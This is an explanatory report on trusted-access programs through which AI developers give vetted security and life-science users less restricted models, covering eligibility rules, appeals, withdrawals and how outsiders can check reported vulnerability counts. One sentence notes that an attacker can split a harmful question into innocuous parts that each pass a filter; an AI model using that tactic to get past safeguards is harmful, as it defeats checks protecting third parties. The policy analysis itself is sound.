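# Independent review and transparency reporting for access to dual-use AI systems

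## Access programs and the ways outsiders can check them

In a trusted-access program, the developer of an AI model gives vetted people and organizations a more capable or less restricted model than the public gets. In 2026 two American developers, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), opened such programs for computer security and the life sciences. Each company writes its own rules, judges the applicants and decides whom to expel, mostly out of public view. To judge whether a company does this soundly and fairly, outsiders can read its published rules, study any figures it reports on how it applied them, or rely on a review by people who do not work for it.

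### Dual use, and how a program works

Access programs exist because some AI capabilities are dual-use, meaning they can serve both legitimate work and serious harm. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI gave the example of a user who types "find vulnerabilities in my code". That user may want to fix the flaws or to break into a system that runs the code. Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could use the flaw to crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Anthropic told the maintainers, who fixed the flaw, but someone else with the same model could have kept it secret and exploited it.

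*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) discusses a biological question that looks more innocent: which features of viral surface proteins do human antibodies recognize? A vaccine designer needs to know this, but so might someone trying to alter a virus to evade the immune system. An attacker can also split a plainly harmful question into several ordinary ones like this, each of which a filter would let through. Whether a request is safe to answer depends on who is asking and why, and a user can lie about both in a chat window. Wybitul therefore proposes relying on evidence that is harder to fake, such as identity checks, institutional affiliations and biosafety certificates.

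Filters do not yet appear strong enough to replace vetting people. When Anthropic widened Project Glasswing in June 2026, it acknowledged that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards robust enough for a general release of the model's security capabilities.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program follows the usual sequence, starting with filters that apply to everyone. *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* explained that automatic filters blocked some work with almost no defensive purpose, such as writing ransomware, and that the program offered no exemption for it. The filters also blocked "high risk dual use" work, such as exploiting a vulnerability, but defenders could apply for an exemption. Applicants prove who they are, with a photo ID or a company's registration details, and describe their work. Anthropic then assigns them an access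 tier, which has its own permitted uses and requirements. The current page, *Cyber Verification Program*, lists three tiers, from everyday defense to authorized test attacks on systems such as power grids. A higher tier loosens the filters but does not switch them off. Anthropic normally keeps a record of what enrolled users do, and its default terms call for human review of whatever the automatic monitors flag. It may narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

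OpenAI's program also gave users a way to restore access after a false alarm. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a user whose account had been limited by automatic checks could regain access to the model by joining the program, which for an individual meant verifying their identity. The company hoped that very few people would need to do this.

Another technique, besides loosening filters user by user, is to train a model so that certain capabilities stay isolated from the rest. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a way to do this for virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. A developer could then serve different capabilities to different people, but it would still have to decide who gets which.

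### From staged release to the programs of 2026

Developers took on this role gradually. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, and released only the smallest of its four versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the company feared fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. OpenAI released the larger versions in May, August and November, and looked for signs of misuse between releases. Meanwhile, four research groups, at Cornell, the Middlebury Institute, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin, studied the model as partners. OpenAI gave partners the model under a negotiated legal agreement, a secure interface to the larger versions, or both. It also published a generic version of the agreement.

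Nobody can recall a model once others have downloaded it. In 2020, OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own servers and let approved users reach it through an interface. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) named this arrangement and gave a theory of it. The developer lets people use the model without giving them the file, which they could copy or alter. OpenAI sorted uses of GPT-3 into those it considered generally safe, those it disallowed and those it judged case by case. It could also monitor users, change the rules and cut off access. Most of the mechanisms that access programs use in 2026 were therefore already present in GPT-3's release.

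Shevlane acknowledged the main complaint against developer-controlled access, which is that developers might make the wrong decisions about who gets which capability, especially if they have a commercial interest in selling the service, and might not be accountable to anyone for those decisions. He suggested that governments or independent civil-society bodies could set the standards, or that a shared repository could employ experts to decide for many models at once. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) had already suggested a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access, partly so that auditors would not fear losing access after an unflattering finding. Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) described six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. It noted that restricting access leaves critical decisions with the company,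 which adds to its power, and that users can still get around the restrictions by sharing passwords. Writers on cybersecurity later added a more active aim, called "differential access", of shaping access so that defenders gain more than attackers, including by getting tools to defenders who would otherwise go without.

The programs themselves arrived within nine months of 2026:

- On 5 February OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber alongside its model GPT-5.3-Codex. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity on its own risk scale, as Fortune (2026) reported. In mid-April the program grew from a limited group to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders*.
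- On 7 April Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organizations that build or maintain critical software. It added 150 more on 2 June, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).
- On 16 April OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, to qualified business customers in the United States. It opened the model to eligible organizations worldwide on 11 September, according to an update to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). In between, on 29 May, came Rosalind Biodefense, for vetted developers and US government partners.
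- In August Anthropic said it had enrolled the first participants in a life-sciences program that it was setting up with the US government.
- On 6 October Anthropic brought Project Glasswing and its earlier, single-level verification program together in the present three tiers, as it announced in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

For a time in June, the US government had a say in who could use the newest models, O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. Otherwise, the developers mostly kept the role that Shevlane had worried about.

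### Wrong approvals and wrong refusals

A developer that vets applicants can mistakenly approve someone who will misuse the model or refuse someone with a legitimate need.

A wrong approval mostly harms third parties, such as a hospital whose network goes down or, in the worst biological case, a great many people. The developer suffers too, since a scandal would damage its reputation. A wrong refusal harms the applicant first and then the people who depend on the applicant's work, such as users of software whose flaws stay unrepaired, while the developer loses at most a customer.

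A developer relying on its own experience will probably learn more about its wrong approvals than about its wrong refusals. Monitoring may catch a bad user, or a victim may trace an attack back to its source. A wrong refusal prevents work from happening, which leaves no log or incident to investigate. Both companies acknowledge the problem in general terms. Anthropic wrote that it expected "to occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly", but didn't estimate how often. OpenAI, in *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, acknowledged that its standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

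Averages such as an overall refusal rate can make this friction look smaller than it is, because they don't show which users it affects. Wybitul estimates that a badly calibrated system that required verification for every question about pathogens would add friction to only 0.85% of all queries to a model. He thinks developers would probably accept that. But the friction would fall almost entirely on people who study pathogens, and for them it could affect most of a day's questions. He also warns that requiring certificates that some countries do not issue could shut out legitimate researchers there.

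Wybitul's terms, over-refusal and under-refusal, apply to single requests, while wrong refusals and wrong approvals concern whole applications for access. An approved user can still have legitimate requests blocked, as Anthropic warns users it has approved.

Given the same evidence about applicants, a stricter developer wrongly approves fewer of them but wrongly refuses more. Better evidence can reduce both errors, though providing it takes applicants more time and leaves them less privacy.

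### What there is to check, and with what

A developer running an access program decides which capabilities to restrict, who is eligible for them, how to rule on each application, and when to end someone's access. It may handle one of these decisions well and another badly, and the evidence for each is found in a different place.

Deciding which capabilities to restrict is partly a technical question, and the answer depends on what other developers offer. OpenAI expected in February that many models with strong security capabilities would soon be widely available, including some open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Withholding a capability that attackers can download elsewhere hinders defenders and protects few people. Eligibility rules apply to whole classes of applicants. For its first five months, GPT-Rosalind was open only to organizations in the United States, so a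 laboratory in Lisbon was ineligible no matter how carefully OpenAI reviewed applications. For a decision on a single applicant, the questions are narrower, such as whether the evidence met the rule and whether similar applicants got similar answers. When a developer withdraws access, an outsider would want to know what the user did, and whether the developer told the user the reason and let them reply.

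When a developer publishes its access policy, outsiders can criticize which capabilities it restricts and who is eligible to use them. Anyone can compare two developers' policies, or notice that one of them has no appeals process. However, readers cannot tell from the policy whether staff follow it.

A transparency report is a periodic public account of how a developer applied its policy, normally with figures. Decision figures count applications, approvals, refusals, appeals and withdrawals. Outcome figures count what approved users achieved or did, and companies have an obvious reason to prefer them. Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) credits Project Glasswing with helping to uncover more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities. That is good evidence that members used their access, but it provides no information about the organizations that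 Anthropic left out. In a threat report covering December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic (2026) described misuse it had disrupted in seven areas, choosing the most notable cases over typical ones. Those cases help security teams recognize new methods of attack, but they can't be used to calculate a rate of wrong approvals. Decision figures are also limited, because a refusal rate of 20% could mean that a program caught many impostors or that it turned away honest testers from small firms.

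Telling those programs apart requires looking at the applications. An outside review, in which people who do not work for the developer examine a policy or how it is applied, is particularly suited to this. Reviewers with enough access could decide a sample of refusals again, or check whether withdrawals followed the written rules. The developer controls what they can see and publish, which limits both their findings and what the public learns. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to a model's power, would require access for auditors at its upper levels rather than leave it to the developer's goodwill. The staged release board of 2021, by contrast, would have made the access decisions itself and would also have needed checking.

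Reviewing an access policy is a separate job from testing a model, though outsiders may do both. In April 2026 OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model with fewer restrictions on security work, to two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI wrote in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) that they were to evaluate the model's security capabilities and safeguards. Such tests can show whether a capability is dangerous enough to restrict and whether the safeguards work, but not how the company treats applicants. The two bodies could find the safeguards excellent even if the company turned away every small firm that applied. To detect that, a reviewer would need the application files, the reasons for each decision and the record of appeals, but might never have to run the model.

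## What developers publish about who may get access

Anthropic and OpenAI publish their access policies in help pages, application forms and contract terms written mainly for applicants. Anthropic's cybersecurity rules are the most detailed, and copies from July, October and December 2026 differ in ways that matter to applicants.

### Anthropic's three tiers

In December 2026, Anthropic offered three tiers in its Cyber Verification Program. Defense Access covers work such as analyzing malware and confirming that a reported flaw is real. Individuals can apply, including independent researchers, open-source software maintainers, and bug bounty hunters, who look for flaws in companies' products for a reward. The other two tiers are open only to organizations. Red Team Access is for firms and in-house teams that attack systems with the owner's permission, and it lets them develop exploits, which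 are programs that take advantage of a flaw. Specialized Access also allows test attacks on critical infrastructure, such as flight operating systems and the networks that banks use to transfer money. Anthropic thinks Defense Access suits most operators of critical infrastructure, and running a power grid doesn't by itself qualify a company for Specialized Access.

Anthropic also limits how many people in an organization can use the upper tiers. Up to 75 people can have Red Team Access and up to 25 can have Specialized Access, while Defense Access has no default limit. The organization can give access only to members of the team it named in its application. In Claude Console, the company's interface for developers, every administrator counts toward the limit. An organization that exceeds its limit loses access to the program in all its workspaces until it is back under the limit.

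Besides the usual identity check and description of their work, applicants for Defense Access attest to basic account security. For Red Team Access, organizations must also attest to stricter controls, including background checks on staff, and supply evidence that depends on what they are:

- A testing firm needs one credential in its own name, such as full membership in FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, or a recent credit in the CVE catalogue, the standard public list of software flaws.
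- A smaller firm with no such credential needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive-security certificates, and a redacted work contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.
- An in-house team needs proof of its organization's security program, details of the team, confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and some evidence of skill, such as certificates or published research. Government teams can leave out the proof of a security program.

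These rules are specific enough that a firm can largely predict whether it can apply. For example, a company that three experienced testers founded eight months ago was registered too recently to apply as a smaller firm, but a single recent CVE credit in its name would let it apply as an established one. Anthropic warns, however, that fitting one of these descriptions "doesn't guarantee approval", so it could turn down a firm with every credential on the list without breaking a published rule.

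Each tier covers security work on an organization's own code, products and infrastructure, plus independent bug bounty research. A firm that mainly tests other people's systems must first get a tier and then a separate approval for each service it offers, which Anthropic aims to decide in about a week. Until it has that second approval, the firm would be included in any count of approvals but couldn't use the model for its main business.

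Applicants for Specialized Access must show that they have authority to test systemically important systems, and must explain what they can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews every application "in collaboration with the US government". It doesn't name the agency or explain whether officials can veto an applicant, so a rejected organization can't tell who made the decision. In October Anthropic wrote that members of Project Glasswing would move into this tier without new approval for the current models.

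Anthropic aims to decide on applications in two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, though by December it was warning that high demand had slowed Red Team reviews. It sets no target for Specialized Access. An organization that applies for a higher tier but qualifies for a lower one gets the lower one while it waits, which reduces the harm from a slow review.

### How the rules changed between July and December

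In July the program had a single level of access and a target of two business days. Anthropic acknowledged in an appeals section on its help page that it expected some wrong refusals. It asked people to check first whether they had signed in under the organization it had approved, and whether their work was dual-use or in the category that it blocks for everyone. Anyone who still thought the company was wrong could submit an appeal form.

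By October, Anthropic had rewritten the page for the three new tiers, removing the appeals section and the admission of mistakes and raising the target to seven business days. It had also added a list of considerations that could make an organization ineligible. Anthropic considered whether the organization's main business was defensive, whether its identity could be confirmed, the legal environment it operated in, and the risk that someone would divert the model's capabilities or compel the organization to give access. Anthropic was more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, and it asked for more at the higher tiers.

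Anthropic didn't claim that this list was complete or say how much each item counted, so nobody could have used it to work out whether a particular firm would get access. But outsiders could learn from it that Anthropic might refuse a competent, honest defender because of the defender's country or customers.

The December version had no such list. Instead, Anthropic set out the detailed evidence requirements described above. In the October version, it had asked in general terms for verification details, a description of the work and an attestation about security. Anthropic also advised applicants on how to speed up a review, for example by linking to public registries that reviewers can check themselves, since a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. Rejected applicants can apply again after seven days, which Anthropic calls the best option "if something has changed" or if they have stronger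 evidence.

The December rules are better than the October ones for a firm that Anthropic turned down over a missing document, because the firm can see what to add and reapply within days. They do little for a firm that supplied everything and believes Anthropic misjudged it. In an appeal, someone at Anthropic reviews the same evidence again and may find a mistake. A firm that reapplies has to submit something new or hope that a second reading of the old material goes better. Anthropic can also record a successful reapplication as an ordinary approval, so even complete decision figures might not show that its first decision was wrong.

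Anthropic may still hear appeals. *Identity verification*, another of its help pages, lists reviewing an appeal as one reason to look up an applicant's identity records. But as of December, the program's own page doesn't explain how to appeal.

Read literally, Anthropic's December wording on withdrawing access protects members slightly better than its October wording, though it sounds harsher. In October, Anthropic reserved the right to "review, narrow, or withdraw a grant" without conditions. In December, it added the words "sole discretion", but it also added a ground for acting, which is activity that violates its policies. Anthropic does not promise in either version to give a reason or to hear the user's side first.

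Over the same months, Anthropic relaxed its rule on data retention. Some customers have zero data retention, under which the company doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers. In April, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* application form listed these organizations as ineligible. In July, they could join by setting up a separate workspace with retention on. By October, an organization that already had an exemption for certain models could use the whole program without retention. Everyone else must still accept retention. The stored records would help an outside reviewer judge whether a withdrawal of access was fair, so an exemption protects a customer's confidential code but makes later review harder.

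In a notice dated 6 October, which was still on the page in December, Anthropic announced the new tiers and models but did not mention that it had removed the appeals section and the reasons for ineligibility. Readers could have learned of the removals only from older copies of the page.

### OpenAI's rules for cybersecurity

OpenAI now runs Trusted Access for Cyber under the name Daybreak. In August it added two tiers, Blue and Red, as Ticong reported in *OpenAI Gives Approved Security Providers Access to Advanced Daybreak Cyber Models* (2026). With Blue, some of OpenAI's general models refuse fewer defensive requests. Red is for authorized attacks and vulnerability research, and gives access to models that OpenAI built for security work. One of these, GPT-6 Cyber, requires additional approval.

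At OpenAI, as at Anthropic, individuals can apply only for the lower tier. OpenAI says some individuals may have Red "as an exception", but it offers no way to ask for an exception and hasn't published criteria for granting one.

OpenAI publishes exact requirements for account security but only vague criteria for deciding who gets access. It expects individuals to be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and own a physical security key, a small device that proves who is signing in. Its troubleshooting guide names two models of key that it doesn't accept. The only criteria it lists for the decision are identity and trust checks, "risk considerations", the intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Anthropic's rules state that accreditation by CREST, an industry body, counts in a testing firm's favor. OpenAI doesn't publish what would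 count, so a firm has to apply to find out.

Access can also depend on location. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region and can't approve accounts where it is unavailable. Neither OpenAI's help pages nor Anthropic's October list named the affected countries, so a security engineer abroad may not learn of the restriction before applying.

According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, organizations fill in a form and complete a business check by Persona, an identity-verification company. OpenAI then carries out "internal eligibility and suitability checks", which it doesn't describe, and says whether the organization qualifies for Blue, Red or both. Persona also holds the identity documents and selfies of Anthropic's applicants. A reviewer re-examining a refusal by either developer might therefore need Persona's records too.

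OpenAI tells rejected applicants very little. It says its support staff cannot override a verification decision or give details of the checks behind it. An applicant can try again if the verification software offers another attempt. OpenAI doesn't give a target time for decisions. If it withdraws access because a user's plan or security settings no longer qualify, the user does get a notice explaining which requirement has changed. The user can then correct the problem, but OpenAI doesn't guarantee to restore access.

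In the same guide, OpenAI says that correcting a technical fault in its verification process led it to remove some individuals' Blue access. "This was our error," it wrote, and it apologized for the disruption. The affected users had to apply again under the current requirements, with no guarantee of approval. The wording suggests that the fault had let people through without a proper check, but OpenAI doesn't explain the fault or give the number of accounts. It's also unclear whether most of these users were qualified defenders or people OpenAI should never have approved. Still, OpenAI admitted a specific error, while Anthropic's July statement only predicted that errors would happen.

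Under the program's terms, OpenAI can suspend or end access without a refund, "in its sole discretion", when it considers this necessary to protect its services "or its business". The terms don't require a violation. This looks broader than the clause on Anthropic's help page, but the comparison is rough because members of Anthropic's program also accept separate terms.

OpenAI's customers must also cover third-party claims that arise when someone uses their approved accounts in breach of the terms, and the usual limits on their liability don't apply. A bank can bear that risk more easily than a small consultancy. Some legitimate defenders may therefore decide not to apply, and refusal rates would not include them.

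### The life-science programs

OpenAI offers biologists several routes to access. One is a special access program for select institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers each applicant's governance, biosafety and security. Another route gives vetted organizations its general models for biological work. In *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, OpenAI asks these organizations for a verifiable identity and affiliation, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. Permitted work can range from vaccine development to supervised teaching, but organizations may do only what they described in their application.

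The form also asks customers to confirm that they have internal controls, including a channel for reporting misconduct, basic precautions against dishonest insiders, and a named person who monitors how staff use the program. A university or drug company probably already has most of these controls, but a four-person start-up may have to create them, and a scientist without an institution can't apply. Customers also agree to report suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours. OpenAI gives no target time for decisions and no way to contest a refusal, and it can end access on the same broad grounds as in its cyber program.

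One useful difference in Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program is that approvals expire. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) recorded terms of 365 days for standard access and about 182 days for high-risk access. Neither company gives an end date for approvals in its cyber program. When approvals expire, the company has to recheck people it may have approved wrongly, but everyone else has to spend time proving their case again.

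A separate Anthropic scheme, AI for Science, awards free credits for using its models. Anthropic checks applications for biosecurity concerns and calls its judging decisions "final and binding". Contests often have such a rule, and it does less harm there than in a trusted-access program, because a scientist who is refused credits can still pay to use a model. An applicant rejected from a trusted-access program can't buy the restricted capability from that developer.

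The table compares the published rules of the two cyber programs with those of OpenAI's program for biology research.

| | Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program (December 2026) | OpenAI, Trusted Access for Cyber (Daybreak) | OpenAI, Trusted Access for Biology Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Individuals for the lowest tier; organizations for all three | Individuals for Blue; organizations for Blue and Red | Organizations |
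| Criteria | Specific credentials and security controls for each tier | Exact account-security rules for individuals; broad factors for the decision | Identity, affiliation, fit with the institution's mission, internal controls |
| Reasons for refusal | General list in October, none in December | Support staff cannot give details of the checks | No commitment to give any |
| Target decision time | Two days, two weeks or none, depending on tier | None | None |
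| After a refusal | New application after seven days | Another attempt if the software offers one | No stated route |
| Withdrawal | At Anthropic's discretion if it sees a violation | At OpenAI's discretion, without refund | At OpenAI's discretion, without refund |
| Length of approval | No stated limit | No stated limit | No stated limit |
| Data retention | Mandatory, with exemptions | Separate from approval; customers request zero retention themselves | No rule specific to the program |

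### Lavinda's study of academic access

Lavinda, a chemist at Yeshiva University, has compared program documents more systematically, though mostly for a different kind of access. The study covers programs through which academics get AI models or computing power for research, often as free seats or credits. Anthropic's life-sciences program is the only one that is clearly a trusted-access program.

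On 19 September 2026, Lavinda saved the public pages of 15 access routes. A route qualified for the study if it offered advanced models or computing suited to AI, named academic or nonprofit researchers as its users, published its terms, and was accepting applications or planned to. Ten routes qualified, of which OpenAI and Anthropic ran six, a US public agency one, and universities or a consortium three. Lavinda left out two general cloud-credit programs and three schemes whose deadlines had passed.

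Lavinda then wrote a codebook of ten questions about topics such as eligibility, duration and liability, and tested it on three programs before finalizing it. The questions were answered from the saved pages in two coding passes, each done with the help of an AI model and without access to the other pass's answers.

Both passes found explicit eligibility criteria in nine of the ten programs, but six programs didn't state how long access would last, and seven reported no measure of use or results. Each pass found only three hidden prerequisites in the whole set, though Lavinda had expected many. These are steps that the researcher's institution would have to take but that the eligibility rules left out.

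None of the six programs that OpenAI and Anthropic ran had published a measure of use or results for its own recipients, a worse record than the seven-in-ten figure suggests. Only ChatGPT for Academic Researchers counted as reporting anything about use, and Lavinda notes that its figures described how scientists in general use ChatGPT rather than how the program's members used it.

To show how far the two passes agreed, Lavinda gives Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance:

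κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa was 1 for duration and for whether a program restricted the type of institution. It was much lower on questions that called for judgment, such as whether a researcher who received an award could use it as intended without further action by the institution. On that question, the two passes gave the same answer for five of the ten programs. Given the mix of answers in each pass, chance alone would have produced about three matches, so kappa was (0.50 − 0.31) / (1 − 0.31), or 0.275. For the number of eligibility conditions, kappa was 0.231. One pass counted 54 conditions and the other 37, largely because a long application form can count as one condition or as many.

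The main findings still hold. Kappa for reported measures was only 0.492, but the disagreements were about what kind of measure a program had reported. In both passes, the same seven programs were coded as reporting no measures of use or results. Liability was coded as unstated in five programs in one pass and seven in the other, and Lavinda sensibly reports the range. The passes shared a codebook, and perhaps a model, so both could repeat the same mistake, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than agreement between two independent readers. The sample is also small and mostly American, and the study's sole author has access through one of the programs. The codebook didn't include a question about appeals or reasons for refusal, so the study can't show whether the gaps in the cyber programs are typical.

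Lavinda also followed one award at a US university, a 25-seat workspace under the team plan that Anthropic offers to lead researchers at academic and nonprofit institutions. University policy required staff to contact the IT department before acquiring any AI product, even a free one. Under the policy, the vendor-management office would then route the request for validation. Lavinda sent a request that ruled out confidential data and received an automatic ticket. The university had not given a substantive answer after 18 days, and still hadn't when the paper came out.

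This is a single case, described by Lavinda, who took part in it. Others can't check the account because the university's name and the original documents remain private. It can't show how often such requests stall, and the delay was the university's, not Anthropic's. But it illustrates how an institution can publish a procedure that doesn't lead to a decision in a given case. Meanwhile, the developer could count all 25 seats as awarded. Lavinda proposes that programs also track how many awards lead to use, how long that takes, and whether the work is still going after, say, 90 days.

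### Promises that applicants can test

Some of Anthropic's rules are specific enough for applicants to notice when the company doesn't follow them. A researcher who has waited three weeks for Defense Access knows that Anthropic missed its target time. Anthropic also promises that a firm that qualifies for Defense Access will get it while its application for Red Team Access is under review, so a firm left with nothing during that time knows that the company broke its rules. Applicants can download a copy of their application, so a firm that Anthropic turned down can show others what it submitted. OpenAI's applicants can check less, because its rules include no deadline and no list of credentials that would normally be enough.

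A wrong refusal is much harder to prove from the published rules. Suppose a testing firm with CREST accreditation and full membership in FIRST applies for Red Team Access, and Anthropic turns it down. Reviewers may have found signs of fraud, or they may have overlooked an attachment. Either would be consistent with the published rules, because meeting the criteria doesn't guarantee access. Two developers could even publish identical rules while one approved nine in ten such firms and the other approved one in ten. To tell them apart, an outsider would need at least the number of firms that applied to each developer and the number each approved.

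## What developers' own reports count

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published how many applicants its cybersecurity programs received or how many it refused. Both have given rough totals for the people and organizations they let in. They have disclosed much more about results, such as the number of software flaws their models helped find. Anthropic published some of its results in enough detail for outsiders to recount them, and those who did found discrepancies.

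### Totals for approved users

When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April, it named 12 launch partners, including itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also gave access to more than 40 other organizations that it didn't name. At launch, outsiders could therefore identify only about a fifth of the members.

Anthropic didn't name any of the roughly 150 organizations it added in June, but it reported that they were based in more than 15 countries and covered power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This estimate seems to be the closest Anthropic has come to explaining its choices, but Anthropic didn't present it as a threshold that other organizations could try to meet. Some members presumably fell below that figure and were chosen for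 other reasons.

The 150 still had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they could use the model, and the company doesn't appear to have reported how many did. It's also unclear whether organizations applied to join Glasswing. If Anthropic drew up the list itself, it may have refused very few. A count of refusals would then leave out the more important mistake of overlooking an organization that never had a chance to apply.

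OpenAI's totals are larger but vaguer. Its mid-April figures of thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams were for a planned expansion, not current members, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Two days later, OpenAI named 17 companies that had signed up, eight of them banks or investment firms. At the end of April, it listed the kinds of organizations it wanted to admit next, from cloud providers to school districts and water utilities, but gave no numbers for them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies*.

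OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), published on 3 September, gives the latest total. It reports that "thousands of defenders across 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces" were using the program. A workspace is an account that a team shares, and one company can have several, so OpenAI may have approved far fewer than 2,000 companies. The total also combines OpenAI's Blue and Red tiers, so a reader can't tell whether it had approved 20 organizations for Red or 1,000.

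These totals count different kinds of access, so they don't show that OpenAI is ten times as generous as Anthropic. Glasswing members got a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release, while Blue only loosens the filters on OpenAI's general models. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program would be a better comparison, but Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a total for it.

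### The 90-day promise

In the April announcement, Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days (by 6 July) on what it had learned and on "the vulnerabilities fixed and improvements made that can be disclosed".

Anthropic published an update on 22 May, halfway through the period. Its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and several reported finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser.

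Anthropic also reported on its own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. Claude Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and estimated that 6,202 of them were high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had examined 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 1,587 were real, but confirmed only 1,094 as high or critical.

The update arguably fulfilled the promise six weeks early, because it contained both lessons and a count of fixes. But the count was limited. Of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, 75 had patches. The update gave the total number of flaws the partners had found, but not the number that had been fixed. Anthropic said it would provide "much more detail" once patches were widely in use, but it doesn't appear to have published a second report around the July deadline.

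Anthropic had promised to report on outcomes, which did not require explaining how it chose its partners. The May update includes neither that explanation nor the number of organizations that asked to join.

In October, Reuters reported that Glasswing partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic's open-source scanning had found 5,500 more between April and October. More than 33,000 of these were rated high or critical. Anthropic called the figures a likely undercount because it had surveyed only a limited number of partners, and it expected the true impact to be at least five times higher.

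That multiplier could be right if the survey covered about a fifth of the partners and the others were finding flaws at the same rate. But the partners with the most to report may have been the most likely to answer, in which case the multiplier is too high. Reuters doesn't say how many partners were surveyed or who verified the flaws.

Two days after releasing these totals, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that the project had not yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". That statement is more useful than the totals for judging the project's success, because attackers can still exploit a flaw that has been found but not fixed.

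### How far outsiders can check the results

Since May, Anthropic has kept a public dashboard of the flaws it finds in open-source software. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, told a security mailing list of its first figures: Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects and knew of 97 patches. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew of 629 patches, so the share known to be patched had doubled from about 6% to 12%.

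For many findings, Anthropic also publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from the full description of the flaw. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw. Once Anthropic publishes the description, usually after the maintainers have had time to make a fix, anyone can recompute the hash to check whether Anthropic has changed the description since publishing the hash. This check can't show that the flaw was serious or that Anthropic listed every finding.

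Outsiders have made good use of this detail. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the dashboard with the ledger, the list of individual findings behind it. In early September Anthropic counted 421 patched flaws on the dashboard, but the ledger marked only 202 as fixed. Garrity also noted that Anthropic had not updated the ledger from its launch on 22 May until shortly before he wrote, so it added nothing to the ledger around the July deadline.

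Garrity's comparison of severity ratings matters more for the headline figures. Of the flaws that both Claude and a project's maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. Anthropic didn't say in its May update who rated the partners' 10,000 serious flaws. If the partners relied on the model's ratings, maintainers could consider far fewer of those flaws serious.

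In November the security company VulnCheck published another recount by Garrity, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It found 217 fixes in the ledger and compared them with all 37,966 possible flaws that Claude had flagged. The fairer comparison is with the 5,087 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, who can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about. Including the unreported ones makes the project look like an almost complete failure. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked VulnCheck's criticism against the dashboard and concluded that it was partly right and partly based on a misreading of Anthropic's figures.

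VulnCheck also doubted Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of the findings reviewed by outside firms were real, because the ledger listed more than 1,600 duplicates. But Anthropic counts a duplicate of a real flaw as real, so the rate doesn't show how many of the flaws were new. Duplicates did inflate some of the other totals. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the company lowered three of them in November after finding that many of the flaws it had reported were duplicates of its other findings.

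The 94.2% also shouldn't be applied to everything Anthropic sends out. About 63% of the flaws it had reported went to maintainers without a check by an outside firm. Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects, OSS Scanner, likewise leaves much of the checking to maintainers. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from the service, confirmed six as minor flaws and were still assessing nine.

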